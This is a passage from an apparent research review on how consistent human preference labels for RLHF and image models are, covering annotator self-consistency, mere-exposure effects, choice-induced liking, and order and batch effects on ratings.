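*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher rates of inconsistency. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preference labels. The paper argues that many labels do not record real preferences, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion.

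The researchers used two existing text datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' answers in conversation. In PluriHarms, people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. They used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

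When someone gives the same item two different scores, the difference must come from the person or the circumstances. Different scores for items that are merely similar may be justified, because a person who scores two pictures of a castle 80 and 60 may like the first one more.

This problem affects both datasets. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, people scored different answers to the same or nearly the same prompt, and one answer may well have been better. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran the calculation on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs and found that 55% were inconsistent. That rate barely changed between loosely similar prompts and identical ones, as one would expect if the scores depended mainly on the answers.

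Only 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, answer and model. Their scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person scored the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These are real conflicts, although earlier parts of the conversation could have affected some of them. At this step, the researchers did not count how often people scored identical items consistently, so the 44 cases do not show how often such conflicts occur.

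PluriHarms contains no identical prompts, so its 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar ones. The researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful in four of those pairs. In one of the four, the first prompt asked how a school recorded grades, and the second asked what personal details it kept on students. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51. The 35.7% includes people who gave the two prompts different scores, even though many of them were doing what the researchers thought they should.

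The fairest figures come from the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, where 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. Even these differences partly reflect wording. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems got average scores of 80 and 65, so one wording seemed more dangerous to people in general. For two harmless questions about the education of bank executives, only 5% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

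Ghafouri and colleagues also warn about removing inconsistent annotators. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Here they measure inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, so someone who draws sharp distinctions between prompts could look inconsistent. A team that screens image labellers this way could remove people with a particular taste while thinking it was removing noise. It would be safer to test consistency by showing labellers identical images more than once.

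### Similarity ratings and error marking

People can be much steadier on tasks that don't ask for a preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators scored pairs of texts for similarity on a scale from 1 to 5, with instructions not to consider which text was better. Each annotator saw three pairs again in the same session, at least 12 items later and with the two texts in the opposite order.

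The annotators gave the same score on 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer again 68.0% of the time, which is a looser test because the strength of their preference could change.

The kind of task is only one possible explanation. People have more time to forget their answers over three days than over a dozen items, and 24 repeats is a small number. But similarity is easier to define than preference, because it depends on whether two texts share their main points, while a preference depends on which qualities a person happens to weigh most heavily that day.

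These steady judgments were still personal, like private taste in pictures. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other about meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. (Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, compared quality scores with specific criteria for audio descriptions, which are spoken accounts of what is happening on screen, made for blind viewers. Two professional describers, one working in Italian and one in German, gave overall scores to written descriptions from AI systems and human writers and marked errors in them. On repeated items, the overall scores had a kappa of 0.72 for the Italian describer and 0.80 for the German one.

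These are the highest figures for any quality judgment here, but the items varied widely in quality, which probably raised them. The German describer rated the human descriptions 4.1 stars on average and the AI ones 2.0 to 2.4.

The describers' consistency varied widely between individual errors and was highest for faults they could point to in the text. Kappa was 0.56 to 0.72 for ungrammatical language and 0.66 to 0.74 for English-sounding phrasing, but 0.29 for poor descriptions of characters and only 0.04 for gaps in context. Rios and colleagues had only one describer per language, so these values may not hold for other people.

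### The large image datasets

None of the large image-preference datasets appears to have a published figure for how often people repeat their own choices. Their papers report agreement between different people instead. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) measures agreement between its annotators. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) had three annotators judge each of 918,315 pairs of images. *HPSv3* (2025) used 9 to 19 people per item and set an agreement threshold of 0.9. Language-model datasets have the same gap. People rarely score the same output twice in the more widely used ones, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms.

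If nobody's taste changes and each person's errors are independent, people will on average agree with themselves at least as often as two randomly chosen people agree with each other, because two people can differ in taste as well as by mistake. Agreement between people therefore gives a lower limit on how often people agree with themselves, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is noise, which a team needs to know before it reuses the labels.

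Adding repeats would have taken little extra work. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 people made the roughly 798,000 choices in the second Human Preference Dataset, or about 14,000 each. Asking each of them to repeat 100 choices would have added about 0.7% to the work.

*ImageReward* (2023) may allow a partial check of how consistently people label. Its annotators rated images on seven-point scales and then ranked all the images made from the same prompt. An analyst with both records could count how often someone ranked an image above one they had just rated higher. This would reveal careless answers but not changes in judgment over weeks, because the annotators would still remember their ratings.

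Some smaller projects include repeats, but use them to screen participants. *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026) had 29 participants mark defects in 600 AI-generated images, with 12 images shown twice to identify unreliable participants. The same repeats could also be used to estimate noise, if the researchers do so before removing anyone.

### Which labels hold up best

Strong preferences are the best candidates for reuse. The direct evidence is the 73.9% against 58.6% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which is weak on its own. But the Bradley–Terry model gives a reason to expect the same pattern. If one person's choices follow the formula, and the chance of choosing A is p each time, the person will make the same choice twice with probability

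p² + (1 − p)²

With no score gap, the person repeats the choice 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, p is 0.73 and the repeat rate is 61%. With a gap of 2, p is 0.88 and the repeat rate is 79%. The choice should therefore be more stable when someone likes one picture much more than the other, even though nothing about the person has changed.

Labels for specific, visible faults also seem likely to hold up well, judging by the audio descriptions. For images, "the hand has six fingers" should be more repeatable than "the composition feels wrong". People can still overlook visible faults, as the Kenyan lead apparently did with the blindfolds. A second look can correct that kind of error, but it can't settle a choice between two images that seem about equally good.

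Comparisons aren't always easier to repeat than scores. The leads in the disability project first tried comparing images, but had trouble when the images had different kinds of faults. One picture might make a disabled person look childish, while another left out the disability. The leads considered both equally bad and couldn't consistently say which was worse, so the researchers switched to scores. The dataset would record a forced choice between two such pictures as a preference, even though the person might well choose differently the next day.

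Many old datasets do not record how strongly people preferred one picture to the other. Where several people judged each pair, a team could use their agreement as a substitute and keep only the pairs on which nearly everyone chose the same picture. That is reasonable for a model of average taste, but it would discard strong preferences that most people don't share. A team that wants to suit individual users needs each person to rate the strength of their own preferences or to judge some of the pairs again.

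## Experiments on repeated exposure

People who judge old pairs again have already seen the pictures, and this earlier exposure can by itself change how much they like them, which is called the mere-exposure effect. Experiments have found the effect most reliably with simple, unfamiliar material such as foreign characters. Results are mixed for paintings, photographs and AI-generated images, and people sometimes prefer whichever picture is new.

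### The standard experiment

The American psychologist Robert Zajonc described the effect in 1968, using nonsense words, Chinese characters and faces. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, explains that Zajonc used "mere exposure" to mean only that a person was able to perceive the item. The person did not have to think about it or be rewarded for looking at it.

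Most later experiments follow the same plan. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) showed 100 American adults slideshows of Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting, with each slide lasting one second. In each set, two items appeared nine times, two appeared three times and four never appeared. The researchers chose at random which items appeared how often, so the items people saw often were no better to begin with. To hide the study's purpose, they told participants it was about memory. Afterwards, everyone rated all eight items from −3 (dislike) to 3 (like).

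The average rating was −0.28 for items people had never seen, 0.05 for those seen three times and 0.30 for those seen nine times. The first three viewings added 0.33 points and the next six added 0.25, so an early viewing raised the rating, on average, more than twice as much as a later one.

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled the experiments from the first two decades and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Squaring that correlation shows that exposure accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in liking.

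The true average may be lower. Kirby lists five published failures to find the effect and suspects that researchers left others unpublished. *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect*, a doctoral dissertation, reports no effect in its first three experiments, and reports one only after the researcher switched to methods modelled on two older experiments with strong results.

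### Liking that rises and then falls

Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles. The curves trace how liking, recognition and similar judgments change as people see or hear an item more often. For liking, the pooled result fits an upside-down U, which has the form

liking = a + bn − cn²

where n is the number of exposures and b and c are positive. The peak is at n = b / 2c. If b is 0.04 and c is 0.001, for example, liking rises by 0.4 points over 20 exposures and is back where it started after 40. An experiment that stopped at 10 exposures would fit the same formula but would only see the rise slowing down. The pooled curve therefore doesn't mean that liking fell in every experiment.

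Liking does not peak at a single number of exposures that a team could use as a limit for its annotators. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, used this meta-analysis to plan an experiment with Chinese characters and expected liking to rise for up to 20 exposures. Liking for more detailed pictures could change quite differently with exposure.

Montoya and colleagues found the curve for all kinds of visual material but not for sounds. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than 10 seconds or more than a minute. It also appeared whether people saw one item repeatedly or several mixed together, and when they rated the items after seeing all of them.

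The last condition doesn't fit labelling, because annotators judge each picture as it comes up. In *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast the standard experiment with "aesthetic fatigue" experiments, where people judge the same items repeatedly. Several studies of repetition found that ratings fall steadily. Labelling looks more like the fatigue experiments, so a team shouldn't assume that its annotators' liking will rise at first.

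### Why people might like what they have seen before

One explanation is that people like familiar items because they are easier to take in. In another version, people notice this ease but don't realise that it comes from an earlier viewing, so they conclude that they like the item. *When twice is better than once* offers some support for this second version. Liking rose for items that people saw again after several others, but not for items repeated back to back, where the reason for the ease is obvious. However, Kirby points to several experiments in which people liked items more after deliberately memorising them. That is hard to explain if the effect depends on not recognising the item.

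Zajonc's own explanation was that people are slightly wary of anything new and relax once it has proved harmless.

Mrkva and Van Boven attribute the effect of repeated exposure to salience, meaning that an item people see more often than others stands out. They compared older experiments in which Chinese characters appeared nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, these characters scored 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times and −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times. Those scores came from different experiments with different people, so the researchers tested the idea directly. Some participants saw items 9, 18 or 27 times, and others saw them 1, 3 or 9 times. The items seen nine times were liked more when the other items appeared less often, and the absolute number of viewings made no significant difference.

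In the first experiment, the researchers also asked how much each item stood out, how easy it was to process and how uneasy it made people feel. By their estimate, standing out explained a little over a third of the rise in liking, while ease and reduced unease explained about a tenth each. People gave these answers in one sitting, so liking an item may have led some of them to say it stood out. But in a later experiment, showing one item in a different shade of grey from the others was enough to make people like it more.

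Salience alone can't easily explain the effect of exposure. If it were the only cause, seeing a single item repeatedly should have little effect, since the item has nothing to stand out from. Bornstein found no significant effect in that case, but Montoya and colleagues did find their curve. They conclude that no existing theory accounts for all the results.

The rise and fall in liking fits an older theory by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. As *Ex2Vec (2023)*, a paper on modelling users' tastes, summarises it, liking grows as people get used to an item, then falls as they get bored.

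These explanations lead to different predictions for annotators. Some annotators, such as those who labeled the second Human Preference Dataset, judge thousands of images. No experiment described above involved anything similar, so the predictions in the table are inferences.

| Explanation | What it predicts for someone who sees thousands of images |
|---|---|
| Ease of processing | Images in a familiar style seem better, including ones the person has never seen |
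| Reduced wariness | Liking for a strange style rises early and then levels off |
| Salience | Images seen once gain nothing; an image that keeps coming back gains, and opinions of it become stronger |
| Habituation and boredom | Liking for a recurring image or style rises and then falls |

The prediction about whole styles has some direct support. Kirby reports that Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc found in 2000 that repeated exposure also raised liking for similar items that people had never seen, and even for some dissimilar ones.

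How much people like an item depends on what they do with it as well as how often they see it. Kirby had 93 students look at six abstract figures 12 times each, while keeping three of them in mind so that they could respond to them. When the students later chose the more attractive figure from pairs, they favoured those three by a large margin (d = 0.91). Annotators inspect images closely, so exposure might affect them more than it affects someone scrolling through a feed.

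### Paintings, photographs and AI-generated images

James Cutting's 2003 experiment is the best-known evidence that repeated exposure affects which art people prefer. *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes how he briefly showed students famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. Afterwards, these students chose the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen the slides. Smith adds that adults in Cutting's work tended to prefer paintings that appeared more often in library books, while children did not. Years of seeing reproductions could explain the adults' preferences, but adults also learn which paintings they are supposed to admire.

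Meskin and colleagues tested whether exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. They repeatedly showed people work by John Everett Millais, a respected English painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose pictures critics have called kitsch. People came to like Kinkade's paintings less, but not Millais's. In a University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, one of the researchers says that people came to like Millais more. In their article, the researchers claim only that liking for his work did not fall, which is the safer reading.

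The researchers conclude that repeated exposure lets people see how good a painting really is. But the experiment compared only two painters, and Smith notes that three of the researchers had picked Kinkade by their own artistic judgment. Another explanation, the salience theory, is that repeated viewing strengthens whatever opinion a person already has. People who disliked Kinkade's paintings at first would then dislike them more, whatever their quality.

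The choice of pictures could also easily decide the result. When planning further experiments, Meskin and colleagues considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art, then dropped him because his paintings had grown on them. If researchers remove every "bad" painting that they come to like with exposure, the remaining ones will tend to confirm their theory.

Smith's experiments found no increase in liking for art after repeated exposure. In one, 86 people rated 64 abstract paintings after seeing half of them three times. Average liking was almost identical for new and repeated paintings, at about 2.85 out of 5, and the likely range for the effect went no higher than 0.07 standard deviations. Another experiment used 20 paintings and asked some people how much they liked each one and others how much it moved them. Repetition left liking unchanged but lowered the average rating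 for being moved from 3.19 to 2.96. Whether exposure affects a label can therefore depend on how the question is worded.

The method might explain the absence of an effect, because Smith's experiment with Chinese characters did not clearly reproduce the usual result either. Characters viewed five times averaged 3.44, and new ones averaged 3.38. With only 36 people, that difference is compatible with both no effect and an effect of the usual size.

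Smith also tested AI-generated images, showing 88 people surrealist landscapes made with DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI image generator. Some landscapes appeared three times, for three seconds each. The participants then rated 42 landscapes. The average rating was 3.17 for repeated images and 3.13 for new ones, not a significant difference. People were somewhat more likely to think that a repeated image was made by a human, but a larger follow-up did not confirm this.

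Liu and colleagues had 40 people judge 40 black-and-white photographs of buildings as "beautiful" or "not beautiful", then judge them all again after a short break. The overall share of "beautiful" judgments did not change significantly, although brain recordings showed that people processed the ordinary photographs differently the second time. Individual judgments may still have changed, but a single repeat doesn't seem to shift judgments of beauty strongly in one direction.

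### Familiar faces and new scenes

Experiments with relative judgments have found larger effects, but the direction depends on the kind of picture. In *Roles of familiarity and novelty in visual preference judgments are segregated*, Park and colleagues (2010) had people choose between a picture they had seen repeatedly and a new one of the same kind. People tended to prefer the familiar picture when choosing between faces, but the new one when choosing between natural scenes. The shift in preference was gone after a week without the pictures.

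Shimojo, Zheng and Shimojo (2026), in *Novelty Seekers vs. Familiarity Seekers*, found the same pattern for faces and scenes in 46 people, but individuals varied a great deal. A person's overall preference for familiar or new pictures was almost unrelated to whether they sought out new things in daily life (r = −0.08). A questionnaire about everyday habits would therefore be a poor way to find annotators who favour familiar pictures.

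*Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference* (Song, Kwak and Kim, 2021) used the same method with paintings. Each of the 21 participants completed 18 runs of 15 choices. Within a run, every choice paired the same painting with a different new one. To make the comparison fair, the researchers repeated a painting that an earlier group had rated in the middle of its set.

People preferred the familiar painting for simple portraits, but the new one for complex landscapes and for abstract paintings, whether simple or complex. They had no clear preference between familiar and new for complex portraits or simple landscapes. The biases appeared early, and the researchers judged that people had become familiar with the repeated painting by the fourth choice. The participants had no formal art training, but those with less experience of art leaned more towards new pictures when judging simple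 abstract paintings.

The familiarity effect for faces may disappear when people make absolute judgments. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces a varying number of times, waited 5 to 10 minutes, then rated 48 faces from 1 to 5 on how much they thought they would like the person. How often they had seen a face made no difference to their ratings. Both age groups liked younger faces more, so the method could detect differences in liking.

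Chow and colleagues consider whether people are reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face, and whether the mere-exposure effect is weaker than early studies suggested. The type of judgment may also explain the conflict with Park and colleagues. An advantage too small to change a score from 3 to 4 can still decide a close choice between two pictures. Smith suggests that a forced choice might reveal a slight preference for familiar paintings that ratings miss. A direct test would have the same people both score and compare the same pictures after the same exposure.

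### When choosing changes liking

Choosing between two images may change how much an annotator likes them, apart from any effect of seeing them. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each woman choose one of two as a gift, and then asked for new ratings. The women rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower.

For decades, psychologists took this widening gap as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the gap would widen even if choosing had no effect. Suppose Ana gives two pictures a 5, but her lasting preference is 6 for the first and 4 for the second, and noise hid the difference. When she has to choose, she picks the first, revealing a preference that her ratings missed. When she rates the pictures again, her scores are likely to move towards 6 and 4.

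This artefact can be large. Hayashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the two scores the same annotator gave to art. If scores follow a bell curve and people always choose the picture they lastingly prefer, then of two pictures with equal first scores, the chosen one should score about 0.56 standard deviations higher on the second rating. That would be about 0.6 points on the study's seven-point scale, even if nobody's taste had changed.

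Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. The choice can't have widened the gap between that group's ratings, so researchers subtract any widening there from the widening in the group that chose between ratings. Tali Sharot and colleagues used a different design in 2010. Their participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too quickly to see, but the screen showed nothing meaningful. The choice couldn't reveal a preference, yet people later gave a higher rating to the destination they thought they had chosen. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman covered only designs free of the artefact and still found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing seems to change liking, though by less than the early studies implied.

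*Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* shows how hard it is to separate the effects of choosing from those of exposure. People rated 20 paintings by four artists, compared them in pairs, and rated them again. The average rating rose from −0.32 to 0.56, and the amount of change differed between artists. Choosing alone would not obviously raise ratings overall, because every comparison has a winner and a loser. Exposure is a more likely cause, but the study had no group that only rated the paintings twice, so it can't rule out that people just became more generous with the scale.

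The order of the paintings hardly changed, with average ratings before and after exposure correlating at 0.92. A team comparing old and new scores might take the higher average for drift, but its records of which painting people preferred would still be mostly accurate.

### What exposure could do to preference labels

None of these experiments followed annotators through months of work, so their consequences for labelling are inferences.

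Park and colleagues found that the effect of seeing particular pictures disappeared within a week. If an annotator returns after nine months to judge some of the same pairs, exposure from the first round probably has little direct influence on the second. But if the annotator saw some images many times during the first round, the old labels still contain the resulting bias, even though the annotator no longer has it.

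The effect of choosing could make old labels look more reliable than they are. If an annotator picked one of two equally good images at random and came to like it more because they had chosen it, their second choice would tend to match the first. Test–retest agreement would go up, but users who had never made that choice would still have no preference. How long the effect lasts for images is uncertain, so a team should be most careful with repeat judgments made in the same session or week.

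Labelling could also change an annotator's taste more generally. In *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories*, people who practised reflecting on a kind of painting they didn't much like came to like it more and spent longer looking at other examples. Their liking for their favourite kind didn't change. Annotators who have to explain their choices do something similar, so they might become more tolerant of styles that ordinary users still dislike.

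The most immediate risk is in pairs where one image is familiar and the other isn't, as when a team compares each new generator's output with the same reference image. In Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment, items that people had seen nine times scored about 0.39 standard deviations higher than new ones. If scores for two equally good images follow a bell curve and differ by that much on average, the familiar image would score higher 61% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of about 0.45. With the upper limit from Smith's experiment on abstract paintings, the familiar image would score higher only 52% of the time.

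The bias could also run the other way. The results from Song and colleagues suggest that a new generator might win more often on complex landscapes because annotators were tired of the reference image, and less often on simple portraits because they had grown fond of it. A team that looked only at the overall win rate could miss both errors. Using several reference images, and showing each one to the same person no more than two or three times, would reduce the problem. The same precaution makes sense for anchor items, the unchanged images that people judge in each period so that a team can measure drift. A team that records who saw which image and when could check whether an image's win rate changes as people see it more often.

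Exposure may have a more lasting effect on a public that sees one generator's style every day, because there is no week-long break in which the effect could fade. The effect would then amount to drift in preferences for as long as the style stayed common. Cutting's results suggest that people might come to like the style more, while the Kinkade result suggests that they might come to like it less if they thought it poor to begin with. Labels collected before the style spread would not reflect either change. Comparing people who often see AI-generated images with people who rarely do could help test for this effect, although the two groups may differ in taste for other reasons.

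Usage figures are a poor substitute for asking people what they like. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, some of whom talked to chatbots designed to seek a relationship with them. Over four weeks, how much people enjoyed the conversations stopped corresponding to how much they wanted to continue them. The trials studied conversation, not pictures, but people could likewise keep using an image generator after they stopped liking its style.

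## Experiments on order and context

How much people like a picture also depends on what they judged just before it. Researchers have found that an attractive picture can raise the score of the next one (assimilation) or lower it (contrast). Both effects are usually small, but they can bias stored labels if every labeller sees the pictures in the same order.

### Forty paintings in twenty orders

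Kim, Burr and Alais (2019), in *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments*, collected 100 paintings of scenery and still life. Each participant rated the attractiveness of 40 of them, chosen at random, one after another. They then repeated this with the same 40, in a new random order each time, until they had rated each painting 20 times. According to the University of Sydney's *Beauty in the biased eye of the beholder* (2019), 24 people took part and rated the paintings with a slider.

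Because the order kept changing, each painting followed many different ones, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of the same painting after more attractive and less attractive ones. People rated a painting higher after an attractive one and lower after an unattractive one. The effect was strongest when the two paintings were fairly close in attractiveness. It appeared whether people saw each painting for one second or a quarter of a second.

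A similar experiment with pictures of food measured how much the previous picture affects a rating. In *Positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories* (Alais, Burr and Carlson, 2024), 359 people rated the appeal of 150 pictures three times, in random orders. The researchers compared how far each rating was from the person's average for that picture with the difference in appeal between that picture and the one before it. Ratings moved towards the previous picture by up to about 1.05 points, on a slider where the average rating was between 50 and 55. The shift almost disappeared when the two pictures differed greatly in appeal.

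People can't be influenced by a picture they haven't seen yet, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the next picture in place of the previous one. This gave an apparent shift of 0.19 points, which suggests that a small part of the 1.05 points comes from the method.

If the slider ran from 0 to 100, the previous picture shifted a rating by at most about 1% of the scale. Hayashi and colleagues found that two scores from the same person for the same artwork differed by about 13% of the scale on average, so serial dependence of this size explains very little of the noise in individual scores.

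In the food experiment, people whose ratings varied more from one occasion to the next also showed a stronger pull (r = 0.42). Alais and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the visual system combines current and recent impressions. The two usually resemble each other, so combining them cancels out some error, especially when the current impression is uncertain. Cicchini et al. (2024), in *Serial dependence in perception*, also conclude that the bias makes perception more efficient. In labelling, however, it causes errors because consecutive pictures are separate items.

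### The previous picture or the previous answer

Someone who has just set a slider to 80 may leave it near 80 for the next painting, whatever they think of it. Kim's participants rated every painting, so either seeing the previous painting or rating it could have moved the next rating closer to the previous one.

Pegors, Mattar and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments*, separated the effect of the previous answer from the effect of the previous face. People alternated between rating the attractiveness of faces and the darkness of their hair, so the answer before each attractiveness rating did not reflect how attractive the previous face was. Attractiveness ratings still moved towards the previous answer, even though it was about hair, and they moved away from the attractiveness of the previous face. Showing the previous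 face for longer strengthened the shift away from its attractiveness but not the shift towards the previous answer. This suggests that the first shift comes from looking at the face and the second from giving an answer.

Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, found both effects in people's ratings of faces and of how agreeable ringtones were. When people learned the previous item's value after answering, the push disappeared but the pull only weakened. The pull was also weaker, but still present, when people spoke their ratings aloud, so it can't come only from leaving a hand in the same place.

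Xia and colleagues (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of the previous face. They had people rate the same faces twice, in two random orders. To measure how attractive each person found the previous face in one run, they used that person's rating of it from the other run. Ratings moved towards the attractiveness of the previous face. However, someone who rates a face highly in one run usually does so in the other, so this method doesn't fully remove the effect of the previous answer. In a better test, Xia and colleagues had people rate only every other face, and ratings still moved towards the attractiveness of the unrated face before.

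Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, found the same pull when people looked at one artistic photograph without rating it and then rated another. Most of the photographs were of scenes.

Kramer and Pustelnik (2021), in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*, measured each effect separately in 62 volunteers. In one task, people looked at a face for three seconds without rating it, then rated another face from 0 to 9. For each extra point of attractiveness in the unrated face, the rating of the next face fell by 0.14 points. In the other task, people selected a number specified by the researchers, then rated a face. Each extra point in that number raised the rating by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. At that rate, selecting 9 instead of 0 would add less than 0.2 points. These people did not choose the number themselves, so a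 freely chosen answer might still affect the next rating.

### How correlated predictors can mislead

Some of the disagreement about how the previous picture affects ratings may come from the statistics. *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models* (Kramer and Jones, 2020) reports five experiments in which a total of 188 students rated 100 women's faces from 0 to 9. The measure of each face's attractiveness was its average rating from a separate group that had rated the faces earlier.

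In the first experiment, a model that included both the previous rating and the previous face's attractiveness reproduced the pattern that Pegors and colleagues had reported. Each extra point in the previous rating raised the current rating by 0.23, while each extra point in the previous face's attractiveness lowered it by 0.14. Without the previous rating in the model, the effect of the previous face's attractiveness was close to zero (+0.03). In three experiments where the previous face stayed on the screen, the same change to the model gave a positive effect of 0.07 to 0.11. The negative effect also disappeared in a reanalysis of data from Huang and colleagues.

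The estimates change because attractive faces get higher ratings. A face that was one point more attractive received a rating about 0.87 points higher. In the model with both predictors, a more attractive previous face therefore affects the next rating in two ways:

direct effect + effect through the previous rating = −0.14 + (0.87 × 0.23) = +0.06

This is close to the +0.03 that Kramer and Jones found with one predictor. One team can therefore report contrast and another no effect, even if their participants behaved the same way.

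Kramer and Jones go further and conclude that the estimates from the combined model can't be interpreted. Such a model could show contrast where none exists. Suppose, for example, that faces have no effect on each other's ratings, but people feel more generous at some times than at others. Someone who gives a 6 to a face that others rate 4 is probably feeling generous, so their next rating will tend to be high too. A 6 for a face that others also rate 6 is no evidence of generosity. Among faces that received a 6, the less attractive ones will therefore tend to be followed by higher ratings, and the model will treat this as contrast. With the numbers above, generosity alone would produce a pull of 0.23 from the previous rating and a push of 0.20 from the previous face, which is close to what Kramer and Jones found.

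Kramer and Pustelnik's experiment avoids this problem because people didn't rate the previous face and saw the pairs in random order. Its push of 0.14 is therefore better evidence of contrast than the combined models. But it is only one result for faces, and Chang and colleagues found a pull for photographs of scenes.

### When contrast replaces assimilation

Viewing time may determine whether a rating shifts toward the previous image (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). Kramer and Pustelnik note that studies of faces have found assimilation when each face appeared for up to a second, and contrast when it appeared for three seconds or more. Kim's experiment fits this pattern, since people saw each painting for a second or less and showed assimilation. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, however, people saw photographs for three seconds and still showed assimilation. That may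 be because the second photograph was always neutral, or because people also had to watch for a dot while viewing the first.

*Continuous aesthetic judgment of image sequences* (2018) reports that people rating single images at their own pace tended to give a lower rating after a high one and a higher rating after a low one, a contrast effect. When they rated a whole sequence continuously, ratings instead rose when the images started to change and stayed higher than for the same images seen alone. An image's score in a slideshow is therefore not a good substitute for its score when seen alone.

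Labellers usually look at a picture for more than a second, so contrast may be a greater risk for them than assimilation. However, Kramer and Jones cite several studies that found assimilation even with longer viewing times or when people rated faces at their own pace.

How one item affects the rating of the next also depends on how similar the two are. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (Kramer, Jones and Sharma, 2013) describes earlier findings that ratings shift towards the previous item when the two are similar (assimilation) and can shift away from it when they are less similar (contrast). When people rated a mixture of faces and scenes, assimilation weakened when the category changed, and a picture seemed less attractive after an attractive one from the other category.

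Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, tested sets of 75 pictures, with the pictures more alike in some sets than in others. People rated the pictures from 1 to 7, then rated them again twice, once in the original order and once in a new order. If neighbouring pictures affect ratings, the repeat ratings should be closer to the first ones when the order is the same.

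| Pictures | Pull of the previous rating, per point | Spread of changes, same order | Spread of changes, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sunsets | 0.12 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| One model in one outfit | 0.18 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Ellipses, rated for how squashed they were | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the change between a person's two ratings. Changing the order did not significantly affect this spread for the varied photographs or the sunsets. For the nearly identical fashion photographs, it increased the variance of the rating changes by about 13%. The cause might be the neighbouring pictures or a picture's position in the session, since people could become tired or stricter towards the end.

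Images generated from the same prompt are more like the fashion photographs than the varied ones, so teams that ask people to score many versions of one picture in a row should expect stronger order effects than teams that mix prompts. A team that repeats old judgments in their original order may also find slightly better agreement than it would in a new order.

### Why the same image scores lower in a strong batch

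People also adjust to the whole set of pictures they are judging. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range–frequency theory in the 1960s to explain this. According to the theory, a score depends on where an item lies between the worst and best items in the set, and on how many of the other items it beats:

J = w × (s − min) / (max − min) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Here s is how good the image looks, min and max are the values of s for the worst and best images, and N is the number of images. Rank counts up from 1 for the worst image, and w is the weight people give to the range. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score is 1 + 4J.

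Suppose an image has a quality of 60 out of 100, and people give the two parts equal weight (w = 0.5). Its score depends on the other four images in the batch:

| Batch | Quality of the five images | Range part | Frequency part | J | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, 60, 70, 75, 80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Weak | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 |

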